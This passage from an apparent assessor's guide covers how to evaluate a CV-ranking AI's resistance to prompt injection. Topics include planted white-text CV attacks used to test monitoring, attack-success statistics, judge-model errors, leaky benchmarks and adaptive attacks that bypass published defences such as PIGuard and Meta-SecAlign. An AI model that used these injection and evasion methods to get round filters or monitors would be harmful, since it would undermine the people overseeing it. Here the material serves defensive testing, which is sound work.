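The outside copy protects only entries that existed when the company made it. If the company stores a digest every hour, an intruder has up to an hour to rewrite the newest entries. Cryptography cannot solve the problems in the last two rows. If the converter crashes before it writes an entry, or an intruder alters the filter so that it always reports "clean", the chain will still pass every check.

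ETSI's *Require tamper-evident audit logs for administrative actions affecting managed assets*, a proposed addition to the standard EN 304 621, would require a hash chain or an equivalent to protect the log of changes to settings, passwords and user privileges. A product would pass if it recorded the required actions and its integrity check detected tampering. The proposal concerns another kind of product, but the same records would help with the CV ranker, because someone could rewrite its system prompt or raise its alert threshold without altering the log of CVs.

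### Planting attacks to test the monitoring

Even a complete, unaltered log is of little use if nobody notices the attacks in it. As with the scanners, the assessor can check whether the staff who watch for alerts notice attacks by planting some without telling them. The planted CVs should go to a test vacancy so that they don't displace real applicants.

In the illustrative case, the assessor submits 40 CVs with an instruction in white text and follows each one through the company's process.

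| Stage | CVs | Share of the 40 |
|---|---|---|
| The log contains an entry with the filter's decision | 36 | 90% |
| The entry raises an alert | 30 | 75% |
| A member of staff examines the alert within one working day | 24 | 60% |

The monitoring therefore detected 75% of the attacks. With only 40 attempts, the true rate for attacks of this kind could lie anywhere between about 59% and 87%, at 95% confidence. The other rows show where the company has to improve. Four attacks left no usable log entry, so better alert rules would not have caught them. Six left an entry but raised no alert, and staff were slow to examine the alerts for another six. The assessor should also submit ordinary CVs, because a monitor that raised an alert for every CV would catch all 40 attacks.

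The result helps assessors interpret an empty alert log. If each white-text attack independently has a 75% chance of raising an alert, the chance that three all go undetected is 0.25³, or about 1.6%. A month without alerts is then fair evidence that there were fewer than three attacks. Independence is doubtful, though, because three applicants who copied the same template would probably all be caught or all be missed.

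An empty log is weak evidence that no attacks unlike the planted ones occurred. Suppose the monitoring catches only 5% of instructions written in ordinary black type under "Hobbies". The chance that 20 such attacks raise no alert is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, and if the monitoring cannot detect them at all, the log will stay empty however many occur. The company should therefore report the detection rate together with a description of the planted attacks, because the trial does not show that the monitoring detects 75% of all attacks.

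### Incident records

An assessor should be able to learn from an incident record when the attack happened, when the company noticed it, which vacancies it affected, what caused it, and how the company repaired the weakness and tested the repair. The times matter most, because the company may produce an equally tidy report whether it discovered the attack after two days or after five months.

A register with no incidents may mean that nothing happened or that nobody wrote anything down. To tell which, the assessor can start from other records, such as support tickets, complaints from employers and alerts that staff examined. Each should lead to an entry in the register or a reason for leaving one out. If the assessor finds three complaints about suspicious rankings and no corresponding entries, the empty register is evidence against the company.

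The Act's reporting duties are too narrow to define what belongs in the register. Deployers must tell the provider about serious incidents, and providers must report them to the authorities. One manipulated shortlist may not count as serious, so a company that records only what it must report would have no record of the smaller attacks that precede a larger one.

Incident counts are hard to interpret. If recorded incidents rise from two a year to nine after the company improves its monitoring, the ranker may be no weaker than before. Repeated incidents with the same cause are a clearer warning. A company may close an incident after removing one dishonest applicant from a shortlist, which limits the damage but leaves the weakness in place. To check a repair, the assessor can submit the original CV to the current release, then the same CV with its instruction reworded.

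### What certificates and reports examine

Jacobs and colleagues note that, under EU law, the requirements checked in a conformity assessment may relate to a product, process, service, system, person or body. Readers therefore have to check which of these a certificate covers. The common security certificates cover an organisation's management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities and routines. An auditor can examine all of these without testing the ranker on a single CV.

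ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security. The organisation assesses its risks, selects controls and explains its choices in a statement of applicability. ISO/IEC 42001 sets similar requirements for managing AI and adds an assessment of how AI systems may affect people. SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian edition of the European version of ISO/IEC 42001, applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products involving AI. CEN has a separate draft standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system that Article 17 of the AI Act requires, so an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself show that a company complies with that article.

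A SOC 2 report, which is not strictly a certificate, gives an independent accounting firm's opinion on an organisation's controls, judged against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. It describes the auditor's tests and any exceptions, and this detail is more informative than the opinion at the front.

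Some newer schemes also test the product. AIUC-1, launched in 2025 for AI agents, combines an audit of the provider's controls with adversarial tests of the agent.

| Document | What the examiner judges | What it leaves open about the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | How the organisation manages information security | Whether injected text changes the ranking |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How the organisation manages its AI systems and their effects | How a particular version behaves under attack |
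| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The design of selected controls on one date | Whether the controls work in practice |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The design and operation of selected controls over a period | Attacks that those controls do not address |
| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls, plus the results of adversarial tests | Attacks and versions that the tests did not cover |

The assessor should first check what each certificate or report covers. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate might cover the company's offices and payroll but exclude the servers that run the ranker. A SOC 2 report may leave out the cloud provider that hosts the ranker, or cover a period that ended before version 4.1 existed. If a certification scheme includes testing, the assessor also needs the test report, because the certificate alone doesn't show which attacks the testers tried.

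### Checking who issued the certificate

Anyone can issue a certificate, so the issuer's own credentials matter. Accreditation bodies assess certifiers and publish the scope of each accreditation. In August 2026, the American accreditation body IAS listed the certifier Thoropass as accredited for ISO/IEC 27001 certification under ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to all certifiers of management systems, and ISO/IEC 27006-1, which adds requirements for information security (IAS, 2026). That scope would not cover a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001.

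The corresponding standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, which adds to the general rules on certifiers' competence, impartiality and procedures. The audit team must understand AI technology and its risks, and the certifier must allow enough time for the audit given the client's size and its use of AI. These requirements make it less likely that an auditor who knows only conventional IT will approve an AI risk assessment without understanding it. The audit still does not test the ranker, though a competent auditor is more likely to ask why no such test exists.

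Accreditation can also be suspended. IAS's *False Claims of Accreditation* lists organisations that misuse its name, including a Saudi engineering company that was still using the accreditation mark in August 2026 although IAS had suspended its accreditation. ANAB, another American accreditation body, publishes a register of suspended certifiers. The scope of each suspension and the reason for it matter. In 2024 the large certifier SGS had its accreditation suspended for less than three months, for a reason ANAB gives as "voluntary", but the suspension covered only two aerospace standards and has no bearing on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

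### The Delve case

A dispute involving the start-up Delve, which began in March 2026, shows how a customer can lose the use of its security attestations. Delve sold software that automates much of the work of obtaining SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. It had reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper.

A former client, writing under the pseudonym DeepDelver (2026), then alleged in *Delve* that the company had produced fake evidence, written the auditors' conclusions for firms that merely approved them, and skipped major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, a vendor's blog post, repeats the claim that a leaked spreadsheet led to 494 SOC 2 reports with conclusions written in advance. Digital Today reports that Delve's founder denied the allegations and offered all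 customers free new tests and audits.

Other events are not in dispute. LiteLLM, a company whose open-source software connects applications to AI models, had used Delve for two certifications. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM's website described the company as "SOC-2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certified". Apostol's *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* describes how malware that steals login details got into LiteLLM's software through a compromised dependency in late March. LiteLLM left Delve within days. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, LiteLLM's chief executive, Dholakia, announced that the company would seek recertification through Vanta, a rival of Delve, and look for independent auditors. LiteLLM has since announced an updated report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Delve also parted ways with Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed it, as one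 of Delve's founders confirmed in a report that Infinity Compliance reposted.

A company could pass an honest audit and install a poisoned component the following week, so the malware does not prove that the certificates were false. The attack does show how little the certificates revealed about the safety of a particular release. LiteLLM's decision to replace them shows that an attestation can lose its value to customers before anybody has proved it wrong. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies relying on flawed certificates may themselves be liable.

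An assessor who receives a SOC 2 report can ask the auditor directly to confirm that it issued the report, and ask the company who chose and paid the auditor. If the same compliance platform supplied the evidence and found the auditor, the assessor should look more closely at the auditor's independence. The best check is to repeat a few of the auditor's tests. For example, if the report states that the company removes departing employees' access within a day, the assessor can pick ten recent leavers and compare each person's last working day with the time their account was closed.

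### What process evidence adds

An attack test shows how one version of the ranker performed on the day of the test. Applicants will find new tricks afterwards, and the company will change the model. Honest applicants then depend on the company to find and repair new weaknesses, and evidence about its processes helps assessors judge whether it will.

Suppose two companies have rankers that each let an attacker reach the shortlist in 2% of trials. One company examines alerts within a day and usually releases a repair within a week, while the other sends its alerts to a mailbox that nobody reads. A year later, the rankers may differ greatly in security, and nobody could have predicted the difference from the original test results.

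This argument supports relying more on records of what a company has done than on certificates of what it has promised to do. Dated incident reports, repaired releases and the results of planted attacks are hard to produce without a working process. A certificate is weaker evidence because the auditor may have sampled other products or accepted a written procedure that staff rarely follow. It still has some value when an accredited, competent certifier has examined the part of the company that maintains the ranker and returns for the usual follow-up audits.

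Good processes help less when a weakness has no known fix. The company can quickly detect a new injection, block its wording and warn employers, but its language model may still fail to separate instructions from the text of a CV. Fast incident handling then shortens the time each injection works, but an attack test is needed to measure how often an applicant can find a new one.

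## Reading attack-test scores and score histories

Assessors usually receive attack-test results as a percentage, such as "99% of attacks blocked". That figure depends on which cases the testers attack, which attacks they use, how many times they try each case, what rule or model judges whether each try succeeded, and how they average the results. Changing any of these can change the percentage a great deal, even if the system being tested stays the same.

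### How testers calculate a score

A case is one situation that an attacker wants to influence, and a try is one attempt to do so. For the ranker, a case is a "trial" in the company's claim, and each CV submitted during it is a try. The attack success rate per try is the share of tries that succeed, and the rate per case is the share of cases with at least one successful try.

Suppose testers run 50 campaigns of 100 CVs each, and 25 CVs reach the shortlist because of an injection. The rate per try is 25 in 5,000, or 0.5%. The rate per case is 50% if the 25 CVs came from 25 different campaigns, but 2% if they all came from one. The company claims a limit on success over a whole campaign, so the assessor needs the rate per case.

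Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Fable 5.1 gives both rates. The coding and computer-use tests use Shade, an automated attacker from the security firm Gray Swan that refines its injections through practice. The browser test uses injections that attackers prepared against an older model. These results are for Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's detectors for injected instructions.

| Test | Tries per case | Successful tries | Cases with at least one success |
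|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (78%) |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.07% | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Browser use | 10 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 (9%) |

Computer use has the lowest attack success rate per try, but attackers succeeded at least once in a larger share of its cases than in the browser test. This may be because they had 20 times as many tries per case, but with only 14 cases the difference could also be chance.

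Researchers who test classifiers often report accuracy under attack, the share of cases the system still gets right while someone attacks it. Suppose the ranker puts 900 of 1,000 CVs on the correct side of the shortlist line without an attack, and an attack overturns 45 of those correct results. Accuracy under attack is then 85.5%, while the attack success rate is 5%, because it counts only the 900 results that were originally correct. A reader who sees only the 85.5% may blame the attack for errors the ranker would have made anyway, so the assessor also needs the accuracy without an attack, which here is 90%.

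### What no successes in 300 attacks can prove

Suppose the company runs 300 attacks from a fixed list, one try each, and none succeeds. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%, so the upper bound on the success rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of tries approximates this bound.

The bound holds only if the attacks are independent. If the testers pasted each of ten instructions into 30 CVs, and each instruction works either everywhere or nowhere, they have in effect tested ten attacks, and the upper bound is 26%.

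The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the 300, and an applicant doesn't pick attacks at random. If one in 100 of the white-text instructions in circulation works, a random pick succeeds 1% of the time, but an applicant who has read which one works can use it every time.

A bound of 1% per try is also far too weak to support the company's claim, which allows a 2% chance of success over a campaign of 100 tries. If tries are independent, the success rate per try would have to be at most about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Showing this would take about 14,800 independent tries without a success, far more than 300 and about as many as in the 149 campaigns calculated earlier.

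The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios in July 2026. If the scenarios were independent, the same arithmetic gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios in which an attack would succeed. In September, Anthropic reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 110 scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. With the safeguards off, attackers succeeded at least once in seven of the 110. The zero therefore applies to the model together with its safeguards, and a company that builds on the model without them cannot rely on that result.

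### How success grows with the number of tries

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, shows how much the number of tries matters. Gray Swan tested the model with prompt injections from its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a set of attacks that expert testers had developed against leading models and that had each worked on more than one of them. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with one hundred. *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from The Decoder, gives the same figures. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, so the figures are out of date, but the increase with repeated tries is still instructive.

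If each try independently had the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table compares the reported results with this formula and with a simple alternative in which attackers can beat some cases fairly easily and others not at all.

| Tries | Reported success | Every try has a 4.7% chance | 63% of cases have a 7.5% chance per try, the rest none |
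|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The first formula is close at ten tries but badly wrong at 100. The alternative fits all three results, which suggests that the 4.7% average combines easy and hard cases. Attackers beat most of the easy cases within a few dozen tries, and further tries on the hard cases achieved little.

Other mixtures would fit three points about equally well, so the table does not prove that 37% of cases were safe. The 500th try, or an attack outside the collection, might have succeeded on some of them. Similar attacks could also flatten the curve, because an attack that closely resembles a failed one will probably fail too. For the ranker, the assessor should ask for the number of successes in each case. Ten successes spread over ten kinds of vacancy indicate a general weakness, while ten in one kind may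 have a single cause that the company can fix.

The formula for independent tries overstates success when cases differ in difficulty. It can also understate success, because an attacker who learns from each failure may have a better chance on the 50th try than on the first. The applicant in the company's claim, for example, learns after each CV whether it reached the shortlist. Testers can't reliably calculate the result of 100 tries from single tries, so they have to run campaigns of 100.

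#### Figures for newer models

In its September 2026 system card, Anthropic published results from a newer Gray Swan benchmark, which covers indirect prompt injection in coding, tool use and computer use. The benchmark has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

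Among other developers' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, 9.2% at 15 tries, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

The attack success rates after ten tries for Opus 4.5 (33.6%) and Fable 5.1 (0.7%) aren't comparable, because Gray Swan used different scenarios and attacks. Comparisons within one version of the test are more reliable. On the July version, the attack success rate after 15 tries was 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5, according to The Decoder. The newer models are harder to fool with attacks of this kind.

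Fable 5.1's score rests on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, according to Anthropic's breakdown. The true success rate per try could therefore be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.16% at 95% confidence, even if all the runs were independent. The score also averages over uses with different success rates. After 15 tries, attackers had succeeded in 4.1% of computer-use cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the tool-use cases. None of these uses resembles ranking CVs, so a company that builds a CV ranker on Fable 5.1 still has to test the ranker.

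People can also attribute a score to the wrong test when they quote it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) attributes the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% for Opus 4.5 to Shade's coding test, but Anthropic's results for that test, with the model reasoning before it answered, were 0.3% at one try and 10.0% at 200. An assessor who finds a quoted score in the ranker's file should trace it to the original report before comparing it with other scores.

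### How the judge's errors affect the score

The ranker's testers can judge success by ranking each CV with and without the injected text, but many other tests need a language model to read the output and decide whether the attack worked. In the browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Anthropic considers the score conservative because the judge finds nearly all real successes but may count some failures as successes. Anthropic does not report how often the judge makes either error.

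False successes distort the score most when real successes are rare. Suppose attackers make 10,000 tries against the ranker and ten succeed, a true rate of 0.1%. A judge model that recognises 90% of real successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes will report nine real successes and about 100 false ones, a rate of 1.1%. If the company then switches to a judge that wrongly counts only 0.1% of failures, the reported rate falls to about 0.2%. The ranker will look almost six times as secure even though it hasn't changed.

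A panel of judges can remove most false successes. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether attackers could get three Anthropic models to comply with 7,826 kinds of harmful request. Five models judged each apparent success again, and it counted only if at least four confirmed it. If each judge independently accepted 10% of false successes, the panel would accept about 0.05%.

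The same strictness can hide real successes. If each judge recognised 80% of them, at least four of the five would agree on only about 74%. Judges built on similar models may make the same mistakes, which would make a panel less reliable than this calculation suggests. The researchers re-judged only apparent successes, so the second round could correct false alarms but not recover successes that the first judge missed.

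An assessor should check by hand both the attacks the judge counted as successes and those it counted as failures. If the company reports 100 successes and 9,900 failures, people can read every success but may have to sample the failures. If the assessor reads 200 randomly chosen failures and finds no missed success, up to 1.5% of all the failures could still be missed successes, at 95% confidence, or about 150. It also helps to sample the failures most likely to be missed successes, such as CVs that climbed 40 positions. The assessor should record how many verdicts people checked, how they chose them and how often they disagreed with the judge.

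The judge also needs a clear definition of an attack. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested defences against prompt injection on their platform, *PIArena*, and found that many fail when the attacker's goal matches the system's own task. The attack may then consist of false information rather than an instruction. For example, an applicant might write, "Independent assessment: top 1% of candidates," which can raise the score as effectively as an instruction. A rule that compares the two rankings will count this as a successful attack, but a model looking for injected commands may not. The company has to state whether such false information counts as an attack, and keep the same definition from one version to the next.

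### Why a line of scores rises

Companies often present a score history, a record of a system's test scores across versions or dates. Rising scores look like steady improvement. In this illustrative history, testers attack a CV-screening system with 300 CVs and report the share that stayed off the shortlist.

| Version of the ranker | CVs kept off the shortlist | Tries per CV | Other changes since the previous test |
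|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 88% | 10 | None recorded |
| 4.0 | 94% | 10 | Engineers used the successful attacks to tune the filter |
| 4.1 | 98% | 3 | A different model judges success, and the filter deletes more text |

The rise from 88% to 94% may reflect a better defence, or the filter may now recognise the wording of these particular attacks but miss paraphrases. The rise from 94% to 98% could come entirely from cutting the number of tries from ten to three, which would raise an unchanged ranker's score by about that much if tries are independent. The new judge could also have raised the score, and the more aggressive filter may have blocked attacks in ways that also harmed honest applicants.

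Changes of this kind also affect published scores. In Gray Swan's newer benchmark, the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 after 15 tries was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September. Between those dates, Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, and began to include answers from an older model that takes over when a classifier blocks a request. Comparing Opus 5's July figure with Fable 5.1's September figure of 1.0% would suggest that the success rate fell by half, but comparing the two models' September figures shows a fall of almost four-fifths.

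Test settings can change without anyone noticing. Gray Swan found that test runs for some earlier system cards were labeled "without thinking" although the models could reason before answering, because a default setting in Anthropic's interface had changed. In the corrected computer-use results, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in 0.18% of tries with reasoning and 3.57% without it, so a wrong label can misstate the success rate by a factor of about 20.

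Sometimes a score mostly reflects the behavior of a model other than the one being tested. In Shade's coding test, a classifier diverted requests from Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The combined score is the relevant one for customers, who use the combined system. But the score could change sharply if Anthropic made the classifier divert fewer requests, even if both models stayed the same.

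A stronger attacker can even reverse the robustness ranking of two models. After Gray Swan trained Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, Shade's success rate per try on the same 40 coding scenarios rose from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5, and from 9.26% to 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Opus 5 went from looking more robust than Fable 5.1 to looking less robust. Narisetty and colleagues explain that a score on a fixed benchmark measures resistance to known attacks, but people read it as resistance to attackers in general.

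A drop in measured robustness also needs careful reading, because the model may have become weaker or the attacks stronger. In computer use, Shade's attacks never succeeded in 200 tries against Opus 4.5 when the model reasoned first, so Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. For the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reports that attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% within 200 tries, in a test with a graphical interface and no safeguards. Running the new attacks against Opus 4.5 would distinguish between the two explanations.

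### Checking a score history

The company should keep a frozen copy of every version it has scored, including the system prompt, settings and any outside model it calls. The assessor can then run today's test, with today's judge and number of tries, on both version 3.9 and version 4.1, so that their scores are comparable. Keeping a full copy is harder when the ranker calls a hosted model that its developer may withdraw. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor on 9 November 2026, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A company that switched its product to the new model that day could not carry over its old scores.

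#### Unpublished cases and test leakage

A test leaks when its cases reach the people who build the defence or the data used to train it. The assessor can check for leakage by comparing results on the old attacks with results on new ones that the company has never seen. Suppose version 4.1 fails on six of 300 old attacks (2%) and 27 of 300 new ones (9%). The gap is seven percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly three to 11 points.

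The unpublished attacks may be harder. Version 3.9 can help settle this, because the company built it before tuning the filter on the old list. If 3.9 fails equally often on both lists, the lists are about equally hard, and the gap in 4.1 is good evidence of tuning to the test. The assessor should give the company the total but withhold the text of the new attacks for as long as possible, since engineers can tune the filter to any case they have read.

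A test can also make a model look worse if people tailored the attacks to that model. Gray Swan builds its benchmark from attacks that people submit in public competitions, and models that took part usually score worse for this reason, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. Anthropic also keeps the 110 environments of its browser test out of training. Both precautions are sensible, but the assessor still needs the side-by-side comparison to measure how much leakage remains.

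#### Repeat runs

Language models can respond differently to the same attack, so one run per version is not enough. Narisetty and colleagues averaged their results over three runs. The assessor should see each run as well as the average. If three runs of version 4.1 give four, nine and six successful attacks, a drop from nine to five between versions is not evidence of improvement.

Several differences in Anthropic's results are probably noise. Anthropic describes two successes in 2,800 tries against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5 as indistinguishable. In the original Shade coding test, when detectors were added to Claude Sonnet 5 running without reasoning, the attack success rate rose from 0.15% to 0.20% of tries, and the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from four to seven. Chance is the more likely explanation, because a detector that only screens for injections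 is unlikely to help an attacker.

Repeating a test does not make up for a small number of cases. A thousand more runs on the same 14 scenarios would give a precise result for those 14 but no information about any other scenario. To test the ranker, the company needs more vacancies and applicants as well as more runs.

#### Task performance

A ranker that rejects every CV has an attack success rate of zero, so Geng and colleagues report that rate together with utility, a measure of how well the system performs its intended task. They also call for testing the system on uncontaminated inputs, because some detectors return a standard rejection message whenever they suspect an attack.

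For the ranker, the company should report how accurately each version ranks honest CVs and how many of them the filter alters. An average may not show which applicants are harmed most. For example, an applicant for a security job might quote a prompt injection when describing her work, and the stricter filter in version 4.1 might delete the paragraph that best shows her qualifications. If the attack-test score rises from 94% to 98% while the share of honest CVs that lose text rises from 1% to 6%, the assessor should not record the change simply as an improvement.

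### Finding regressions

A score history is most useful for detecting regressions, where a new version fails at something an earlier one handled. Even an old, public list of attacks works for this. If version 4.0 blocked an attack in every repeated run and version 4.1 regularly lets it through, the ranker has become weaker against that attack.

The assessor should compare the versions attack by attack, because totals can hide what changed. Suppose six of 300 attacks succeed against version 4.0 and 15 against 4.1. Version 4.1 blocks two of the attacks that worked against 4.0 but lets through 11 that 4.0 blocked. If the new version were neither better nor worse overall, each of these 13 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to two would occur only about 2% of the time, so the regression is probably real. Examining the 11 attacks may also reveal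 the cause, such as a new PDF converter that passes on text the old one discarded.

Security can improve in one respect and decline in another, so a single line on a chart is rarely enough. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use without Anthropic's extra safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A chart of injection scores alone would show no decline. The ranker's history should keep separate lines for hidden text, visible instructions and false credentials, with the number of cases and tries beside each score.

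## What happens to good scores when the attacker adapts

A fixed list of old attacks is good at catching regressions, but companies also use such lists to show that a system resists attackers. *AutoPI* (2026), a paper on automated attack testing, notes that most reported attack success rates still come from fixed sets. Many of the good scores fall sharply when researchers attack the same defences with methods that adapt to them.

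### The precedent in image recognition

Researchers first ran into this problem with image classifiers. An attacker who has a classifier's parameters can calculate a gradient, which indicates how a small change to each pixel would affect the output, and use it to build an image that the classifier gets wrong. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker. Images that fooled the classifier still existed, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner developed other ways to find them.

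Later developers therefore tried adaptive attacks on their own defences before publishing. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still circumvented 13 of these defences. No single strategy would have beaten all 13, and they concluded that adaptive attacks need careful tuning to each defence and so cannot be automated. An assessor who reads "we tested adaptive attacks" in a report still has to find out how hard the testers tried to break the defence.

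Also in 2020, Croce and Hein published a standard set of image attacks that needs no manual tuning, and Croce and others set up RobustBench, a leaderboard that compares classifiers under standard attacks. These tools expose many weak defences with little effort because attack algorithms for images are fast and strong. Language models have no equivalent yet. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated attacks on language models are slow and expensive, and that skilled people routinely do better.

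### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, reported attacks on 12 published defences. Some defences target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get a model to produce content its developer prohibits. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

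The team used four families of attack. Gradient-based methods calculate which changes to the text would help the attacker. Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write attacks by rewarding the ones that work. Search methods keep the most promising attacks and have a language model vary them. In the fourth, more than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences. For each defence, the team chose the attack it thought most likely to succeed.

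| How the defence works | Defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds instructions or markers to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Trains the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| Screens text with a separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for all three |
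| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Runs a hidden check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching show the contrast most clearly. The team tested both on AgentDojo, a simulated office where an AI agent handles email, banking, travel and chat. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded in as few as 1% of cases, while the search attack succeeded in more than 95%. On the same benchmark, the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%.

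The defences failed for different reasons. Those that only reworded the prompt did not measurably change which kinds of attack worked. Trained models resisted the attacks in their training data but not new ones. The injections used against the filters read like routine office notes, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have flagged many harmless documents. The CV ranker's filter has the same difficulty with an instruction disguised as a line under "Hobbies".

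On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people were compared with one program. Even so, a company that has run only automated attacks may have missed some that a person would find.

Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge cannot explain the results. They also warn against ranking the defences by these percentages, because they tested the defences on different benchmarks. Part of the rise in attack success may come from repetition, since an adaptive attacker gets many tries at each case and a fixed attack often gets only one.

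### How large the gap was in 2026

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on seven existing defences. The study took the most successful attack of each kind against each defence and averaged the results. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, fixed attacks succeeded in 21.7% of cases on average and adaptive attacks in 41.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

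These gaps are hard to interpret because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive attacks on only 40. The researchers chose those 40 because the undefended model was already vulnerable in them, which may have inflated the adaptive results. Comparing each defence with the undefended model under the same kind of attack removes much of this problem. On Qwen3-4B, the filter PIGuard cut the average success rate of fixed attacks from 33.3% to 3.3%. It gave no measurable protection against adaptive attacks, whose average success rate was 32.1% without the filter and 33.8% with it.

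Their own defence, RETA, held up much better. It uses a varied collection of generated attacks to train the model to check each action against the user's request. On Qwen3-4B, the most successful adaptive attack beat it in three of 40 cases (7.5%), so the true rate could be as high as about 20%, at 95% confidence.

Geng and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same 13 datasets on their platform, PIArena, which makes the comparison cleaner. In their adaptive attack, a small language model rewrites an injection based on how the defence responded. The table gives the average attack success rate and the system's performance on its normal task without an attack.

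| Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Task performance (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 99% | 0.74 |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 86% | 0.74 |
| SecAlign++ (Meta-SecAlign) | 7% | 21% | 0.58 |
| DataSentinel | 12% | 45% | 0.55 |
| DataFilter | 22% | 58% | 0.63 |
| PIGuard | 22% | 79% | 0.72 |
| PromptGuard | 25% | 92% | 0.66 |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 92% | 0.74 |
| Attention Tracker | 0% | 1% | 0.15 |

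A buyer who looked only at task performance and results against the fixed attack would choose PISanitizer, but it let 86% of the adaptive attacks through. Attention Tracker resisted almost all attacks, but it rejected so much harmless text that the system became nearly useless.

An attacker can adapt with little information or effort. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with an attack that refines an injection over six rounds, using only its success rate as feedback. On agents running GPT-4o-mini, success rates rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard, from 7.2% to 15.4% against Protect AI and from 12.6% to 33.4% against DataFilter. Several designs that restrict what the agent may do, regardless of its model's output, resisted the attack better.

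Against some weak defences, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the fixed one, partly because Ma and colleagues required every new injection to differ from the original injections. An assessor who has both scores should use the score from whichever attack succeeded more often, because a real attacker can choose either method.

### Why the same defence gets such different scores

Researchers have tested Meta-SecAlign and PIGuard repeatedly, with very different results under adaptive attack.

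| Study | Attack | Meta-SecAlign | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Search with a large computing budget | 96% | 71% |
| Yin and colleagues | Language model trained to beat the defence | 87% | – |
| Geng and colleagues | Small language model that rewrites injections | 21% | 79% |
| He and colleagues | Average of six attacks, Qwen3-4B | 12.5% | 33.8% |
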